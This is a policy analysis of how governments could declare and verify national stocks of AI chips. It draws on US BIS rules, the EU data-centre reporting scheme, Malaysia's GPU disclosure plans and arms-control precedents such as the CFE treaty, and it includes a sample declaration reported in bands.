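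Because the threshold applied to each cluster, a company with 20 separate clusters, each with 20,000 H100s, could own 400,000 of them and report none. The draft was also unclear about whether companies had to report existing clusters. The order covered possessing a cluster, but the draft regulation covered only "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, which describes additions to a stock. BIS's explanatory text mentions companies that "have developed" clusters, so BIS may have meant to include existing ones. After each notification, BIS would send the company questions. The required topics all concerned AI models, so BIS could have asked about a cluster's location and size but did not have to.

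A company that had reported once and had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. This confirmation, which resembles the Register's nil return, would have let BIS tell a company with nothing new to report from one that had missed a deadline.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The act also bars the government from publishing what it collects unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. BIS had already used this power in January 2024 for a mandatory survey of AI developers.

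President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. A second order, published that month (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The *Regulatory Reform Report* for the 2025 fiscal year does not list the proposal among the Commerce Department's completed actions, so BIS may have let it lapse without formally withdrawing it.

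### The European data-centre scheme

The European Union requires operators to report on much smaller sites. The threshold is 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry association EUDCA. With as much compute per kilowatt as the Abilene data centre in Texas, a site of that size would hold about 430 H100-equivalents, less than a hundredth of the American threshold.

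Data center operators send yearly figures to a European database, directly or through a national platform. Data Center Dynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved* lists floor area, installed power, energy and water consumption, waste heat and the volume of data, among other items. Accelerators are not on the list because the scheme is meant to save energy. A site that reports 100 megawatts of IT power could hold anywhere from zero to 86,000 H100-equivalents.

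EUDCA says the EU publishes data from operators' filings only as totals for each member state and for the EU as a whole. The European Commission (2026) notes in a draft rule on labelling data centres that operators must also publish some information themselves.

Compliance started slowly even though reporting is a legal duty. In August 2024, a month before the first deadline, most member states had not yet written the directive into national law, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New sustainability reporting requirements for data centers in the EU* (2024). The Uptime Institute explained that operators could also omit 2023 figures they had no systems to collect. These were start-up problems and don't show how well the scheme works now. A company can count its accelerators more easily than it can measure waste heat, so adding a line for accelerators to the existing form would probably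 be the simplest way for the EU to learn its own compute stock.

### Malaysia's plan and the American rule of November 2026

Malaysia has come closer to asking for a count of chips. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes) they import, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He later said the duty would apply only to chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so the figures would leave out Huawei's chips. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

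An import count also overstates a country's stock if chips are re-exported without being recorded. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). On 1 December he asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers, telling parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." A defence ministry would rarely need a foreign government's help to find out who owns tanks in its country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that customs officials wanted the list partly to monitor whether the equipment was later shipped elsewhere.

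The United States is collecting more information about chips abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

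Shipments to Malaysia and four other countries also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. In that case, reports to BIS replace the licence. Law firms disagree about who files these reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter does, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report monthly. Either way, BIS will hold a record of chips in Malaysia that the Malaysian government may lack.

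### Chip registries in research on AI agreements

Researchers have proposed much fuller declarations as part of possible AI treaties. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which states tell an international organization the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of their most advanced AI chips. States would also declare the machines that make the chips. Apart from limited time in transit, they could keep the chips only at certain kinds of site, such as data centres, factories and storage facilities.

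Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips that are at undeclared locations or lack the required features, rather than try to account for every chip. Such a registry would resemble the CFE treaty's lists of units and bases more than the Register's one number per category. Because it would include the chip-making machines, it could help inspectors estimate domestic production.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes visits to declared data centres to check their total computing power and chip models, and to look for tampering. Chip identifiers would help inspectors notice if an owner moved accelerators they had already counted to the next site before they arrived.

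States could also register buildings instead of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule covering every data centre above 5 megawatts and argues that monitoring chips is better. The rule would apply to hundreds or thousands of sites, most of them without AI chips and some running classified government networks. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre power served purposes other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but the problem with classified sites remains.

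Governments would also have to agree on which unit to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) distinguishes an AI chip from an accelerator, a circuit board with a chip and memory, and from a server, which encloses several accelerators. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so a government that counted servers would report an eighth of the number that a government counting accelerators would report for the same equipment.

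Most of these designs assume that states have already accepted a rule about AI that needs verifying, just as the CFE declarations helped verify that treaty's limits on weapons. They show how declarations could work but are less useful for persuading governments to make them without such a rule.

### What the United States and China have discussed

The US and China, the two countries with the most compute, have begun talks on AI, but not on declaring compute stocks. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, and China's government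 confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the two governments' statements did not specify what information each side would share about an incident.

In November Bessent said the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these plans mentions compute declarations, and there is no public sign that they have come up in any other official talks.

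Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An exchange of compute data would also need mandatory company reporting and protection for sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could manage.

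### The dispute over declaring stocks

The main argument for declaring stocks is that transfer reports leave out chips made at home. Judging by Epoch's figures, a perfect record of China's legal imports would probably miss more than half of the compute the country obtained legally, as well as all the smuggled chips. If governments later wanted to limit compute, they would also need to know how much each country had at the start.

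Opponents can argue that a list of sites would help an attacker choose targets, since data centres, unlike tanks, cannot be moved after their locations are declared. Companies would also worry about competitors learning how fast they are expanding and which chips they prefer. BIS called the information it wanted in 2024 "extremely sensitive". And a declared total would not show whether the chips were used to train military systems or to choose advertisements, so governments might take these risks and learn little.

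The danger of exposing targets is a good reason to withhold site lists but not national totals, which contain no locations. That reason is also weaker for the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, than for small sites and those used by armed forces. The claim that a declaration adds little is fair for the United States, because outsiders can already estimate its total well, but not for China. The United States would therefore learn much more from an exchange than China would, and this imbalance is probably the hardest obstacle.

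### Transfers first or stocks from the start

The Register began with transfers and was supposed to add holdings soon afterwards, but more than 30 years later it still only invites states to report them. Parties to the CFE treaty, by contrast, declared their holdings when they signed. If governments want figures for compute stocks, the arms record suggests requiring them in the first agreement, because states that benefit from leaving them out can block attempts to add them later.

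For countries that import all their accelerators, starting with transfers would work better for chips than it did for tanks, because a few years of reports would reveal most of the stock. Transfer reports would miss the chips that a country makes and keeps.

As a compromise, states could report every accelerator they added during the year, whether imported or made at home, as the Inter-American convention required for weapons. This would treat importers and producers alike without asking for existing stocks. But where purchases are growing fast, the additions would soon reveal most of the stock, so a government determined to hide its total would have almost as much reason to refuse as if it were asked to declare the stock itself.

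The strongest objection to asking governments to declare their stocks immediately is that fewer would join. The Register receives far fewer declarations of holdings than reports on transfers. But high participation is worth less if the agreement leaves out the chips outsiders know least about. Governments could reduce the initial risk by making their first declarations at the same time and giving only broad ranges.

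### Requests and company filing

A request would probably bring in more declarations of AI compute than an invitation. The Register's record doesn't prove this, because the items it requests are also less sensitive than those it only invites states to report. Small arms are a useful precedent, since the experts moved them from an optional form to a regular request on a trial basis. The trial let doubtful governments agree without committing permanently.

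A request to declare compute would also make a country's failure to reply more revealing. Many countries have few accelerators and could easily file a nil return or report a low number. A country with several visible data centres could hardly claim to have nothing to report.

Even a legal duty did not keep governments reporting under the Inter-American convention, which is a reason to doubt that they would declare compute. But the convention's members had little to gain from reporting or to lose by stopping. Governments could have more reason to declare compute if the request were part of an exchange. A request alone would not persuade a government that doesn't mind being seen to refuse.

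Government capacity matters more for compute than for tanks, as Malaysia shows, so companies would have to file first and governments would add up the results. Officials could then check one company's declaration against another's records, a kind of partner report for stocks that the Register never had. No foreign government has a record of a tank that an army bought at home, but several companies may have records of the same accelerator: the seller, the owner and, where the owner rents space, the operator of the data centre. If an owner declares 20,000 accelerators and the seller's invoices show 26,000, officials would know which companies to question.

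Companies may object that their contracts forbid disclosure. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most Malaysian operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients and that those renting out space might not know who ultimately used the chips. A stock declaration can avoid much of this problem if owners report only how many accelerators they have and where. But it would not reveal remote rentals by Chinese customers, which the American rule of November 2026 is meant to control.

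### Who should see the figures

The arms evidence favours a closed exchange for detailed data. Most OSCE members have promised to give each other data on their forces that they do not give to the Register. Rules on computing also tend to keep details private. BIS promised confidentiality in 2024, and the EU publishes only totals from its database.

But secrecy does more harm with compute than with arms, because independent researchers do much of the checking that is possible today. Epoch could compare a published total with company accounts, satellite images and its own estimates of chip production. If governments shared their totals only with each other, only they could make these comparisons, and some have few people who can do so.

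Publishing national totals while sharing site data only among governments would preserve most of the outside scrutiny. Site data could still leak, and Russia made a similar complaint about information on its own bases. A government worried about leaks could publish only its national totals, provided the rules let others withhold their site data from it in return.

### A sample declaration in bands

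Reporting in bands is a compromise between publishing an exact total and publishing a list of sites. The table below shows an invented country with 800,000 H100-equivalents at 56 sites. Two of the band boundaries come from American rules. The lowest, 750 H100-equivalents, is about the limit in the rule on remote access, and 50,000 is the 2024 threshold for clusters counted in 8-bit operations. The government publishes the first two columns, observers can calculate the third, and only the government knows the last.

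| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Declared sites | What observers can infer | True amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 to 10,000 | 40 | 30,000 to 400,000 | 120,000 |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 12 | 120,000 to 600,000 | 300,000 |
| 50,000 to 200,000 | 4 | 200,000 to 800,000 | 380,000 |
| All | 56 | 350,000 to 1.8 million | 800,000 |

Observers calculate each range by multiplying the number of sites in a band by the band's lowest and highest figures. The highest possible total is five times the lowest, a wider range than outsiders' present uncertainty about China. The declaration doesn't reveal locations or owners, but its count of four sites in the top band may still help rivals. A rival that has found three of these sites on satellite images would know to look for a fourth, and one that has found five would know that the declaration is false.

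If each of those four sites is a single cluster, the 2024 US threshold would have covered only those sites and missed more than half of the country's compute.

Suppose the government also publishes its national total in bands of 250,000 chips, here 750,000 to 1 million. For China, this would be far more precise than anything outsiders have now, but they still couldn't tell where the chips came from. If the stock grows from 800,000 to 1.2 million the next year, the government declares between 1 and 1.25 million, and observers know only that the stock grew by between zero and 500,000. Suppose partners recorded net imports of 250,000 and the country retired no chips. Exact declarations would show growth of 400,000, so the other 150,000 chips must have come from domestic factories or smugglers. With the bands, the number from those sources could be anything from zero to 250,000.

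For this reason, China might accept bands and the United States might find them less useful. The bands would also need regular revision, because in a market that triples in a year, a country could move through several of them between declarations.

### Reciprocal release and inspections

The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) exchanged their data at the same time, and NATO governments eventually stopped sending theirs to Russia after Russia had stopped sending its own. A compute exchange could also give states access to others' data only if they declared their own, with a neutral body holding each declaration until all had arrived. But withholding American data would be a weak penalty for China, which can already read much of it in company accounts.

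The United States would therefore have to offer something more. It could declare the compute its armed forces and intelligence agencies use, which would give China new information, but Washington would probably refuse. It could also offer access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a partial precedent. It let providers in most countries buy more American chips if they met security standards and agreed to strict reporting, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. However, the rule barred China from advanced chips altogether, and BIS never enforced it before rescinding it in November 2026. American negotiators cannot offer China access to chips as long as export controls stay outside the talks.

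Inspectors could check declarations by visiting a sample of sites, as they did under the CFE treaty. With eight random visits a year to the 56 sites in the example, they would have a one-in-seven chance of finding a single false entry. Compute is more concentrated than tanks, though, so inspectors could check more of it by choosing sites by size. Visiting the four largest would cover nearly half of the country's accelerators.

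A host might fear that inspectors would learn about its software or find weak points to sabotage. Inspectors could count servers and read identifiers on a few of them without needing to see what the machines are doing. They would still see the building's layout, so a military site might remain closed to them, much as CFE hosts could keep inspectors away from sensitive points.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites cannot find undeclared ones. Sales records would help with Nvidia's chips, because a site left out of the declaration would leave some deliveries unexplained. No foreign seller has such records for Huawei's chips inside China, where the check is most needed. An agreement would also need to allow inspections of undeclared places, as the CFE treaty did, with satellite images to help inspectors choose where to look. A large data centre would be hard to hide for long, but a government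 willing to spread its accelerators over many small buildings could still keep some out of the count.
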